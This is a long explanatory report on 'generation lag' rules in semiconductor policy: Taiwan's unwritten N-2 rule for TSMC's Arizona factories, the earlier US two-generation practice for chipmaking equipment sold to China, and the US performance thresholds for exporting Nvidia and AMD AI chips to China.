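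The latest official statement came on 8 December 2026, when Liu Shu-pin, an opposition legislator, questioned Premier Cho and the science minister, Wu Cheng-wen, in the legislature. According to 報新聞's *N-2原則未明文化* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, Wu said that the government was "of course" following N-2, but admitted that the rule was not written down. When Liu asked for its legal basis and its review and monitoring procedures, Wu called it a consensus with the industry and did not cite Article 22. Cho called it a tacit understanding and confirmed that it had no written provisions or timetable.

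Wu did mention one way of influencing TSMC, saying that his council had a representative on the company's board and that the two communicated closely. A board member may learn of a plan long before the investment reviewers do. But one seat does not give the government control of the company, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone has used the seat to delay a factory.

### Counting TSMC's generations

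TSMC's successive chip processes are N3 (3 nanometres), N2 (2 nanometres), A16 (1.6 nanometres) and A14 (1.4 nanometres). TSMC began volume production of N3 in Taiwan at the end of 2022 and of N2 about three years later. Taipei Times reported in January 2026 that A16 would follow in the second half of 2026. Wu expects A14 production to begin in the second half of 2027, although TSMC planned to start in 2028 when it announced the process in April 2025.

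The rule is hard to apply to A16, which an official could reasonably call either a new generation or a version of the 2-nanometre process, N2. Tom's Hardware describes A16 as an improved version of N2 in which power reaches the transistors from the back of the chip.

Wu told the legislature that, as a rule of thumb, multiplying the current process size by 0.7 gives the next generation. By this rule, 3 nanometres leads to about 2 and then 1.4, so the 1.6-nanometre process, A16, is not a separate generation. He also told Liu that 2 nanometres was the most advanced process in mass production. A16 should have started by then, so either it was late or Wu did not count it separately.

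Other accounts do count A16, TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process, as a generation. Data Center Dynamics said that under the old N-1 rule, TSMC could have made 2-nanometre chips abroad once A16 reached volume production in Taiwan. Lin's explanation of N-2 is harder to follow. Lin said that if TSMC developed a 1.2- or 1.4-nanometre process at home, it could take only its 1.6-nanometre process abroad. If every process counts as a generation, 1.6 nanometres is two generations behind 1.2 but only one behind 1.4.

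The choice changes the dates on which TSMC could start making each kind of chip abroad:

| Rule | 3 nanometres allowed from | 2 nanometres allowed from |
|---|---|---|
| N-1, A16 counted as a generation | End of 2025 | Second half of 2026 |
| N-1, A16 not counted | End of 2025 | Second half of 2027 |
| N-2, A16 counted as a generation | Second half of 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
| N-2, A16 not counted | Second half of 2027 | About the second half of 2029 |
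| *Planned start in Arizona* | *Second half of 2027* | *2028* |

The table uses the planned date for A16 and Wu's date for 1.4 nanometres. The last date under N-2 assumes that a process of about 1 nanometre follows two years later. If 1.4 nanometres arrives in 2028 instead, every date that depends on it moves back.

TSMC's Arizona plans satisfy N-1 whether or not A16 counts as a generation. They also satisfy N-2 if it does. If it doesn't, the 3-nanometre factory would meet N-2 only if TSMC had begun 1.4-nanometre production in Taiwan by the time the factory opened. The 2-nanometre factory would break the rule unless TSMC delayed it by a year or more. Counting A16 as a generation would therefore allow TSMC to make 2-nanometre chips in Arizona about two years earlier under N-2.

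The first Arizona factory shows that the date of the comparison also matters. It began volume production at 4 nanometres in late 2024. That process belongs to the 5-nanometre generation, so the factory was one generation behind Taiwan, which was making 3-nanometre chips. About a year later, Taiwan started 2-nanometre production, so the Arizona factory was two generations behind and satisfied N-2, although nothing there had changed.

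Wu compares the two countries' chip technology as of the date the overseas factory starts production. He defended the 3-nanometre factory by saying that Taiwan would have moved on to 1.4 nanometres by the time the factory was ready. As with the Nanjing factory in 2015, approval therefore seems to rest on TSMC's promise of a newer process at home. If that process is late, the government has to decide whether to keep a finished factory idle.

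Production of 3-nanometre chips will reach Arizona nearly five years after it began in Taiwan, but the planned gap for 2-nanometre chips is only two to three years. Both factories could still satisfy the N-2 rule, which requires overseas factories to stay at least two generations behind those in Taiwan, if the A16 process counts as a separate generation.

### Tariffs and four more factories

The US government has wanted TSMC to move more of its production to the United States, and sooner. Under a trade agreement announced in January 2026, the United States cut its tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. In return, Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States, and the Taiwanese government would provide credit guarantees for another $250 billion. Chipmakers that build American factories also get exemptions from any tariffs the United States imposes on chips for national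 security reasons. The agreement therefore rewards TSMC for moving production abroad, which Taiwan's rule is supposed to slow.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the aim was to move 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States by the end of President Trump's term in January 2029. That looks impossible, because a factory takes at least two years to build, and Taipei Times did not expect all six of the Arizona factories TSMC had then planned to be in volume production until after 2030. Kung Ming-hsin, by then Taiwan's economy minister, forecast that the United States would make 20% of chips at 5 nanometres and below by 2036, and Taiwan 80%.

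On 16 July 2026 TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, announced a further $100 billion for Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona* (2026) reported that the money would pay for four more chip factories using 2-nanometre and more advanced processes. Wei gave no timetable and said the pace would depend on the market and customer demand.

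The US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* attributed the investment to the January agreement. Wei attributed it to strong demand from American customers. Both explanations are plausible, since tariff exemptions are worth more to a company whose customers already want chips made in America. Two weeks earlier, before TSMC had confirmed any new investment, Trump had said that the company was doubling its operations in Arizona. Kung responded that only TSMC could say whether it planned more factories, according to *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (Tseng, Lin and Chao, 2026).

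The cabinet responded to the July announcement by promising to keep most of TSMC's capacity and its most advanced technology in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan*, 2026). It did not mention N-2. This promise is much easier to keep than N-2, because TSMC's most advanced technology would still be in Taiwan if Arizona were only one generation behind. Keeping most of the capacity in Taiwan doesn't require any generation gap.

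On capacity, the government has a fairly good case. After the July announcement, TSMC's plans for the United States came to 12 chip and packaging facilities, while it planned to build 13 over the next several years in Taiwan, where it already had many. But Taiwan's share looks less secure for the newest chips. Even before the July announcement, TSMC estimated that about 30% of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below would be in the United States, compared with Kung's 20% for the wider group that includes 5- and 3-nanometre chips. The two estimates may not refer to the same year, but if both are true at the same time, America's share will be largest in the technology that a generation lag is meant to keep in Taiwan.

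### Bargaining power and customers

Supporters of a lag want foreign governments to keep depending on factories in Taiwan. People often call this dependence Taiwan's "silicon shield", on the theory that other countries will help defend an island whose chips they can't replace. A factory in Arizona that was only slightly behind would make Taiwan easier to replace, especially if the factory could expand quickly in a crisis. A two-generation lag gives a larger margin, but the protection also depends on how many chips the United States can make and whether its most important products need the newest chips.

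The shield argument concerns allies, while most export controls aim to keep military technology from adversaries. The Global Taiwan Institute criticised the Article 22 reform for this reason, arguing that Taiwan was still mainly protecting its industry's competitiveness when other democracies had shifted their investment reviews towards national security. The reform did not cover investment in China, because separate laws deal with that.

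A formal rule could also strengthen Taiwan's position in negotiations. Lee Wen-chieh, an economist at National Chengchi University, argued in November 2025 that TSMC was at a disadvantage because it dealt with foreign governments without its own government's support. He said that after the company's $100 billion announcement that March, the economy ministry merely denied any involvement and said TSMC had made the decision. Lee wanted governments to negotiate with each other, so that Taiwan could ask for something on tariffs or trade in return for a factory. The January 2026 agreement came from roughly this kind of negotiation, but Taiwan used the investment to get lower tariffs and did not visibly win acceptance of a generation lag.

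Liu worried that companies could move out if Taiwan became unstable, and told the ministers that the understanding had no legal basis and the government could not punish companies for breaking it. She was also concerned that they were setting up research centres abroad. Wu answered that companies would struggle to reproduce the Taiwanese model elsewhere and that the original factory for every advanced process would remain in Taiwan. That is a good reason to expect a lag in normal times, but in the emergency Liu described, a company might accept a less efficient factory in exchange for a safer one. The largest opposition party, the Kuomintang, has also prepared a bill to restrict chipmakers' overseas investments, according to TaiwanPlus' *Kuomintang Proposes Law To Restrict Chip Firms' Overseas Investments*.

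The main commercial objection is that customers can go elsewhere. TrendForce's *Samsung Set to Benefit from TSMC's 'N-2' Rule* (2025) relayed South Korean reports that AMD and Google were considering Samsung's factory in Taylor, Texas, for 2-nanometre chips. Samsung was testing samples with AMD, and Google staff had visited the factory to discuss how much it could supply. If TSMC could not make such chips in America, customers that wanted them made there could turn to Samsung, and Taiwan would lose the orders without keeping the United States dependent on it.

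But the same reports suggest that Samsung also appealed to customers because TSMC could not make enough chips. Apple had reserved nearly half of TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity, and other customers were looking for a second supplier. A factory in Arizona would help only if it added to the total supply. The reports show that Samsung is a credible competitor, but not that TSMC has lost any orders because of N-2.

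Tariffs add to the cost of a strict lag. A chipmaker that cannot make its newest chips in America may have to pay tariffs on them or lose customers to one that can. Taiwan would also be withholding its newest technology from the United States, whose military support it needs. Kuo's position in January 2025 was that private companies should decide for themselves. That avoids the conflict with the United States but gives up the leverage Lee wanted the government to use.

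### Would TSMC wait anyway?

The required lag constrains TSMC only if the company would otherwise have opened a factory abroad sooner. Much of the delay in Arizona would exist without any policy. TSMC develops new processes in Taiwan, where most of its research staff work, and starts mass production there first. It then needs at least two years to build a factory abroad. When new generations come about two years apart, a factory abroad that TSMC starts building only after the process works in Taiwan will open about one generation behind. N-1 therefore requires little beyond what TSMC ordinarily does.

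TSMC could shorten the delay by starting construction before the process was ready, and its American customers might pay for that. N-1 would then prevent it from starting the same process in Taiwan and Arizona at once. But TSMC has not announced any such plan, and the 2-nanometre factory would start in 2028 at the earliest, so the gap would be at least two years even without the rule.

There is also little evidence that changes in policy altered TSMC's plans for overseas factories. When Kuo lifted the restriction in January 2025, TSMC's published plan was to make 2-nanometre chips in Arizona in 2028. Officials then adopted N-1 and later N-2, but TSMC went on to promise four more factories at 2 nanometres and below. No minister has named a factory that the government stopped or postponed because of the rule.

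This evidence is limited because TSMC, if it knows what officials will accept, may never propose a factory that would break the rule, and the public would see only the plans that comply. The company's promise to keep its roots in Taiwan and the council's place on its board make that possible. The rule may also be useful to TSMC, which could tell American officials that its own government will not allow it to move faster. Still, ministers have so far interpreted the rule in ways that fit TSMC's schedule, and it is hard to find a case in which the company changed its schedule to comply.

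The 2-nanometre factory in Arizona should be a clearer test of the rule. By Wu's count of generations, N-2 would not allow the factory to start in 2028 unless TSMC was already making chips at about 1 nanometre in Taiwan. Otherwise, the government would have to count A16 as a generation after all, accept a lag of one generation, or ask TSMC to delay a factory that Washington wants.

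## The two-generation practice for chipmaking equipment sold to China

American officials had an unwritten two-generation rule long before Taiwan's ministers announced theirs. It covered chipmaking machines sold to China. The main public account is GAO's April 2002 report on China's chip industry, for which auditors spoke to more than 170 people and visited Chinese factories. In March 2001, the Commerce Department's under secretary for export administration and a senior Defense Department official told the auditors that the United States used export controls to keep Chinese chipmaking at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the commercial state of the art.

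GAO counted each reduction of about 28% in the size of a chip's smallest features as one generation. Two generations of shrinkage let a manufacturer fit nearly four times as many transistors into the same area.

### A practice that three departments denied

Officials used the two-generation practice as a guide to which licences to grant, though the published regulations did not mention generations. Under the regulations, officials were to approve most exports to China, but to refuse or review more closely any items that would directly and significantly help its armed forces in areas such as electronic warfare and air superiority. The control lists also set a fixed threshold of 0.5 micron. By 2001, American, European and Japanese authorities were licensing equipment at least two generations finer than that, so the threshold mostly determined which sales needed a licence.

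When GAO showed its draft to the departments of Commerce, Defense and State, all three denied that the United States had such a policy. But Commerce also wrote in its detailed comments that certain equipment exports "are limited to two generations behind state-of-the-art levels", and that it had sometimes approved better equipment for factories in China that American companies wholly owned. The under secretary confirmed the practice again in January 2002, after leaving office, and the president of the chip industry's trade association described it to a congressional commission the same month. The practice was almost certainly real, though officials seem to have treated it as a starting point rather than a firm limit.

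The rule was unwritten, so companies could not predict decisions, and no department had to explain why the lag should be two generations rather than one or three. GAO found that neither Commerce nor Defense had studied the combined effect of the exports. The government had not completed a foreign availability study of chipmaking equipment since 1987. Companies had not asked for a new one because the last had taken years and was out of date by the time it appeared.

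The choice of two generations also had little to do with weapons. The F-22, then the newest American fighter, used a processor with 0.8-micron features, at least four generations behind what Chinese factories could make. Defense experts told GAO that China had more trouble combining components into reliable weapons than obtaining the components.

### From five generations to one

GAO's figures for the finest features that each country's factories could produce show how the gap changed:

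| Year | China (microns) | United States (microns) | Gap in generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5 | 1 | 4.9 |
| 1994–95 | 3 | 0.35 | 6.5 |
| 1997 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| 1999 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 2.0 |
| 2001–02 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| 2008 | 0.065 | 0.045 | 1.1 |

The last column gives the number of 28% cuts that separate the two figures. The 2008 row comes from a follow-up GAO report. China was furthest behind in the mid-1990s. It was two generations behind in 1999 and less than two behind within about two years. After that, it kept pace with the frontier but didn't get closer.

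The Defense Department disputed the figure for 2001–02, citing a November 2001 press release in which the Chinese chipmaker SMIC said its process was 0.25 micron. That would put China two generations behind, the gap that the practice was meant to maintain, though the department denied that the practice existed. GAO stood by what SMIC's managers had told GAO staff. Even by the department's figure, China had narrowed the gap by more than four generations in about seven years.

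These numbers describe only the best factories. In 2006, 82% of China's chipmaking capacity was four to seven generations old, and about 7% was within one generation of the frontier, according to an industry estimate that GAO cited. The average Chinese factory was thus much further behind than the American practice required, even though the best ones were closer to the frontier than it allowed.

### Why the lag did not hold

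Unlike COCOM, its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, does not let members veto each other's sales. The arrangement began in 1996 and had 33 members by 2002. It is voluntary, names no target countries, and leaves licensing decisions to each government. GAO found that the United States was the only member worried about China's purchases of chipmaking equipment. Members exchanged no information about exports of 97% of the electronics items on the arrangement's lists. They had never adopted a "no undercut" rule, which would have stopped one member from making a sale that another had recently refused.

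In May 1998, for instance, the Commerce Department refused to let Emcore, a New Jersey company, sell a machine to a research institute in Hebei. The machine deposits thin layers of material for specialised chips, including some used in missiles and satellites. A German company, Aixtron, sold the institute an equivalent machine, and the US government could only protest to the German government. The Defense Department pointed out that these chips don't have the kind of generations counted under the two-generation practice, but the case still shows that a refusal achieved little when an ally sold the same equipment.

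SMIC benefited in a similar way in 2001. It had ordered a machine from ETEC, a Californian company, to draw the patterns that chipmakers print onto wafers. The export licence took so long that SMIC cancelled the order and bought from Micronic, a Swedish company. The Commerce Department later allowed ETEC to sell SMIC a more advanced model.

GAO could verify only these two of the six lost sales that the industry reported. American companies usually got their licences. From fiscal year 1997 to 2000, officials reviewed applications worth nearly $1.6 billion for chipmaking equipment and materials. They approved about 65% of the equipment applications and refused outright about half a percent by value.

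Officials considered each sale separately, which made it hard to protect a lead that depended on the combined effect of all the sales. The State Department challenged GAO to name a licensed American export that had contributed significantly to China's military potential. GAO agreed that no single machine would do so but said the danger lay in their cumulative effect. Both can be true, which explains how officials could approve many sensible exports and still end up with a smaller lead than they wanted.

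Licences often limited how fine the resulting chips could be. But engineers could adjust equipment designed for 0.25 to 0.18 micron to produce 0.18 to 0.13 micron, though a smaller share of the chips on each wafer would work. Enforcing the limits required factory visits, and American officials had not checked any of this equipment in China for five years. From 2002 to 2007, the Commerce Department approved another 1,466 licences. It required inspections for 62% of them, but GAO found that checks remained limited. In June 2007, the department created a programme that let selected Chinese companies import some equipment without individual licences.

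Know-how reached China through people as well as machines. GAO described Chinese students returning with American degrees and foreign chipmakers training their Chinese staff. Taiwanese managers ran both SMIC and Grace, the two newest big chipmakers in China. SMIC's founder, Zhang Rujing, was a Taiwanese engineer who had earned his doctorate in Texas. Limits on equipment did not remove what these people already knew about running a factory.

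### SMIC and the leading chipmakers

SMIC, founded in April 2000, combined all these routes. It bought a factory in Tianjin from the American company Motorola in 2003, acquired know-how for memory chips from Germany's Infineon in 2006, and licensed IBM's 45-nanometre process in December 2007. It also took some know-how without permission. SMIC paid $175 million to settle TSMC's first lawsuit in 2005, and a California jury found it liable on 61 of 65 claims in a second case.

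| SMIC's process | Date by which SMIC had it | Leading process at that date | SMIC's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 micron | Early 2002 | 0.13 micron | 2 years or less |
| 90 nanometres | January 2005 | 90 nanometres | about 1 year or less |
| 65 nanometres | July 2008 | 45 nanometres | 1 to 2 years |
| 14 nanometres | November 2019 | 7 nanometres | more than 4 years |
| 7 nanometres | July 2022 | 5 nanometres | about 4 years |
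| N+3 (improved 7 nanometres) | November 2025 | 3 nanometres | about 5 years |

The lags for 2002 and 2008 are GAO's estimates for China's best factories. The other lags compare SMIC with TSMC, which began volume production at 90 nanometres in 2004, 16 in mid-2015 and 7 in 2018. The N+3 lag is measured from N6, TSMC's own improved 7-nanometre process from 2020.

SMIC fell further behind between 2008 and 2019, before the United States singled it out for export restrictions. The Commerce Department began requiring licences for some sales to SMIC only in September 2020. That December it put the company on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. SMIC most likely fell further behind because the newest processes had become much harder to master, since chipmakers had to switch from flat transistors to three-dimensional ones.

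In 2018 SMIC ordered a $120 million lithography machine from the Dutch company ASML. Lithography machines print circuit patterns on wafers, and this one used extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose very short wavelength lets it print finer lines in a single step. The United States persuaded the Netherlands to block the sale, and SMIC never got the machine. Washington had failed to persuade Germany to make a similar refusal in 1998.

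A chipmaker with an advanced process also didn't necessarily use it much. In the third quarter of 2021, SMIC earned only 18% of its wafer revenue from processes of 28 nanometres and finer, and 28% from 0.15 and 0.18 micron processes, which were about two decades old.

### From a sliding scale to fixed lines

On 16 September 2022, Sullivan gave up the "sliding scale" of staying a couple of generations ahead in favour of the largest possible lead. He described the sliding scale as longstanding American practice, although three departments had denied it twenty years earlier. He pointed to the sanctions on Russia, which he said had forced its army to use chips from dishwashers, and concluded that export controls could also impose costs on an adversary and wear down its military capabilities over time. A policy of the largest possible lead has no stopping point, whereas a two-generation lag let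 officials approve whatever fell behind it.

The new equipment rules took effect three weeks later. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the agency argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made it hard to tell where a chip would end up. It therefore based the control on what a factory could make. Thompson Hine's *BIS issues interim final rule to implement additional export controls* (2022), a law firm's summary, lists the thresholds for factories in China:

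- logic chips (processors) with three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below;
- DRAM, the working memory of computers, with a half-pitch (half the spacing between its repeated lines) of 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

Goodwin's *Sweeping New US Export Controls Target China's Semiconductor Industry* (2022) explains that an exporter needed a licence for any item under American jurisdiction that it knew, or had reason to know, would help such a factory make or develop chips. This covered far more than the newest machines. Officials would refuse licences by default for Chinese-owned factories. They would decide case by case for factories owned by companies headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries, which could include a Taiwanese factory in China.

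Two other provisions addressed weaknesses of the old practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended its jurisdiction to more foreign-made goods that depended on American technology or software, which made it harder for some foreign suppliers to replace American ones. It also required American citizens and companies to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips in China, even if the goods involved were foreign, so the rules restricted engineers and their services as well as machines.

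The thresholds for logic chips were already behind SMIC's technology. It had been making 14-nanometre chips since 2019, and analysts had reported its 7-nanometre chips in July 2022. The rules were therefore meant to stop it from expanding and improving advanced production, including by cutting off American parts and services. The thresholds also stayed fixed while leading chipmakers advanced. TSMC's 16-nanometre process was seven years old in October 2022 and three generations behind its best. By December 2026 it was more than eleven years old and five generations behind. Under the old practice, officials would have had grounds by then to allow equipment that makes much finer features.

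### The gap since 2022

SMIC kept advancing without EUV. The phone maker Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in September 2023, and one with the Kirin 9030, a processor made on SMIC's N+3 process, in November 2025. *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (Shilov, 2026) reports that N+3 fits transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6. N+3 also spaces its wires more closely than Intel's much newer 18A process, although 18A fits far more transistors into the same area. N+3 is slower and less energy-efficient than modern processes. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) also reports progress on density and a significant efficiency gap.

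SMIC's lag in generations depends on how it is measured. If N+3 is a 7-nanometre process, SMIC is three generations behind the 2-nanometre chips that TSMC began mass-producing around the end of 2025. The analysis firm TechInsights thinks N+3 is approaching a true equivalent of 5 nanometres, which would make the gap two generations. In *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance as Chinese Tech Sector Adapts* (2026), SMIC co-founder Xie Zhifeng puts the performance of Chinese logic chips at 7- and 5-nanometre levels and argues that whole-system performance matters more than the nanometre label. Xie has an obvious interest in that view, but a buyer who can link many chips together may reasonably agree.

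After four years of seeking the largest possible lead, the United States may have roughly the same two-generation lead it once accepted. That lead is now about five years instead of three or four, because each generation takes longer to arrive.

SMIC's yields are harder to judge, since chipmakers rarely publish them. Without EUV, a manufacturer has to print the finest layers in several passes, and each pass adds cost and the risk of a defect. Good density in one phone chip therefore doesn't show that SMIC can make such chips cheaply or in large numbers. Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that SMIC's limited capacity is a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia's AI chips than Chinese design skills.

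### Held back or sped up

This shortage is the main evidence that the controls held China back. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) describes SMIC as China's only manufacturer of 7-nanometre-class chips for outside customers. Its factories were running at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and it was raising prices, so customers evidently wanted more chips than it could easily supply. SMIC also tried to buy an EUV machine in 2018, which is direct evidence that it would have used better equipment if it could have bought it.

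The same quarter's results also support the opposite reading. James argues that American sanctions gave SMIC a captive market for AI chips, and its revenue rose 36% in a year while its profit nearly tripled. Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported another record in the following quarter, with 91% of sales in China. Industry observers told the paper that the shift to domestic chips had become irreversible, whether Washington tightened or relaxed its controls. If they are right, returning to a two-generation lag would not win back all the customers that American suppliers have lost.

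SMIC's profits are weak evidence of faster technical progress, though. Ma attributes part of the growth to power-management and controller chips, which manufacturers usually make with older processes that the October 2022 thresholds don't cover. China's goal of improving its chipmaking also predates the controls. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) dates China's national chip policy to 2014, and GAO traced the goal to the five-year plan for 1991–95.

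The controls are more likely to have changed which machines Chinese factories buy. In 2006, when the factories could import most of what they wanted, they spent about 97% of their equipment budget on foreign machines. Chinese toolmakers sold them only $56 million of equipment that year, although that was already more than double the 2003 figure, according to GAO. Factories that cannot count on foreign machines have a much stronger reason to test and improve domestic ones.

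The two readings therefore conflict less than they seem to. Refusing to sell China EUV machines probably set SMIC's best chips back several years and gave Chinese toolmakers customers they had struggled to win. The first effect came quickly, but the second takes longer. China had no domestic source of lithography machines in 2008, so it started furthest behind in the equipment that now limits SMIC most.

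## Older AI chips for China

Developers train and run AI models on large numbers of specialised chips, most of them designed by Nvidia. The United States had just given up the "sliding scale" when it first restricted sales of these chips to China in October 2022, and it set fixed thresholds instead. A little over three years later, it agreed to license sales of a chip one generation behind Nvidia's best.

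### The October 2022 thresholds

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it worked on, had to reach 4,800. It also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

Both limits closely match Nvidia's A100, on sale since 2020, which scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Officials set them just low enough to block that chip, whereas in 2000 they had set the supercomputer limit just above a machine they were willing to export.

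A chip needed a licence under this rule only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia slowed the connections and left the arithmetic alone. The A800, which it announced in November 2022, was an A100 that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. In early 2023 Nvidia followed it with the H800, a version of its newest chip, the H100. The H800 scored about 15,800, more than three times the threshold. For several months, Chinese companies could therefore legally buy a chip that did arithmetic as fast as the best American one. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

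The slower connections made the chips less useful in large groups, but apparently not by enough to satisfy the Bureau of Industry and Security. When it revised the rule in October 2023, the bureau said it had learned that some unrestricted chips offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models.

### Total processing performance

The revision dropped the condition about connections and replaced the old score with *total processing performance* (TPP). The basic operation in AI arithmetic multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Let *M* be the number of these operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, and *b* the length of the numbers in bits. Then

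TPP = 2 × M × b.

The formula multiplies by 2 because each operation combines a multiplication and an addition. The H100 can perform about 495 trillion of these operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. If a chip's results differ between number lengths, the highest one counts.

Officials also added limits on *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop buyers from getting round the TPP limit with a larger number of smaller chips. For example, a 300-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 2,000 is far below the 4,800 limit, but eight such chips together match an H100. The chip's density is 6.7, so the rule still restricts it. To get below the density limits, a designer has to spread the same performance over more silicon, which makes each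 unit of computing more expensive.

The thresholds form two tiers:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Officials would normally refuse licences to export upper-tier data-centre chips to China. For lower-tier chips, an exporter could notify the bureau and ship them if the bureau raised no objection within 25 days. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as ordinary graphics cards, fell outside both tiers if their TPP was below 4,800.

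Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the 2023 thresholds. Its TPP was 2,368, just over 1% below the lower tier's threshold of 2,400, and its density was 2.9, below the alternative threshold of 3.2. The 2023 measure covered only arithmetic, and Nvidia again kept performance that it left out. The H20 had only 15% of the H100's TPP, but it could read its memory faster, at 4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35. A chip generating text spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory, so the H20 was much better at running models than its TPP suggests.

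### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. This time officials based the restriction on the speed of the chip's memory and connections. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it could no longer sell. In July the administration reversed the decision, and in August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025.

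On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the government would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's rival chip, the MI325X, for a 25% fee, according to a legal briefing on JD Supra. The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20. It has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Officials would now consider applications case by case if a chip's TPP was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with memory, was below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter also had to meet a long list of conditions, including these:

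- Exports of a given chip to China can total no more than half of the computing power that American customers have bought in the form of that chip since it went on sale.
- Exports must not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity that American customers need for similar or better chips.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment in the United States.
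- The chips must not go to military users, and those users must not get remote access to them.
- If the buyer rents out computing power, it must not pass on models trained on the chips to users the application did not name, unless the bureau agrees.

The testing requirement also let the US government collect a 25% tariff on H200s bound for China, because the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, now had to pass through the United States on the way. The law firm Morgan Lewis noted in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) that the tariff used the same performance thresholds as the export rule.

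The 21,000 limit again looks as if it was set to fit a particular product, AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900, less than half a percent below the limit. But the rule made it harder for companies to design another chip specially for China. According to the bureau's summary, the policy covers only chips already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. The cap on exports has a similar effect, because it limits exports of a chip to half of its American sales and so allows none if the chip isn't sold in the United States.

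### One generation, or one to three years

By January 2026, Nvidia's best chip on sale was the B300. Huawei made the strongest Chinese competitor, the Ascend 910C. The table uses the makers' specifications and published estimates for Huawei:

| Chip | On sale from | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | early 2024 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | early 2025 | about 12,000 | 3.2 |
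| Nvidia H200 | spring 2024 | about 15,800 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | second half of 2025 | about 60,000 | 8.0 |

The B300 has 3.8 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H200. It reaches that score with 4-bit numbers, which are precise enough for running many models but harder to use in training. With 16-bit numbers, it is about 2.5 times as fast as the H200.

The H200's lag in months depends on when the count starts. The chip had been on sale for about 21 months when the January rule appeared. It did arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, which reached customers in late 2022, so measured by speed, the technology was more than three years old. But Nvidia had no clearly better chip until its Blackwell generation began shipping in quantity around the end of 2024, so the H200 had been second-best for only about a year.

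The H200 was also well ahead of what China could make. Its TPP was about 1.3 times the Ascend 910C's and its memory was 1.5 times as fast. Under the plans Huawei published in September 2025, its chips would not match the H200's TPP until late 2027, nearly two years after Washington's decision. A 30% advantage per chip might count as marginal under the rolling threshold that the House Select Committee on the CCP had proposed. Calling it marginal is harder to defend when the number of chips is also considered, because Huawei could not make nearly enough of its own.

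### Dependence and quantity

The administration defended the sales as a way to keep Chinese developers using American technology. When the rule came out, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Lutnick made similar arguments in 2025. These arguments have some merit, because developers who write their software with Nvidia's tools would have to adapt much of it for Huawei's chips.

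Opponents objected that Chinese developers could make up for the H200's age by buying more chips. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, argued in December 2025 that Chinese companies could use H200s to build AI supercomputers comparable to the best American ones, though at a higher cost. Based on the 16-bit figures, about 250,000 H200s have the same total TPP as 100,000 B300s. The H200s need more electricity, space and connections, and they lose some efficiency, as the clusters of the 1990s did. But the work of training large models can be divided fairly well among many chips, and the H200 has the fast connections that Nvidia slowed in the A800 and H800.

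How much the sales could add to China's computing capacity depends mainly on how many chips China can make itself. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If that was right and all of them were 910Cs, 200,000 H200s would provide about 30% more computing power than Huawei's 2025 production. This comparison somewhat overstates the H200s' relative contribution, because other Chinese companies also make AI chips and production has probably grown since. It still suggests that hundreds of thousands of H200s would add a lot of capacity, even though they are a generation old.

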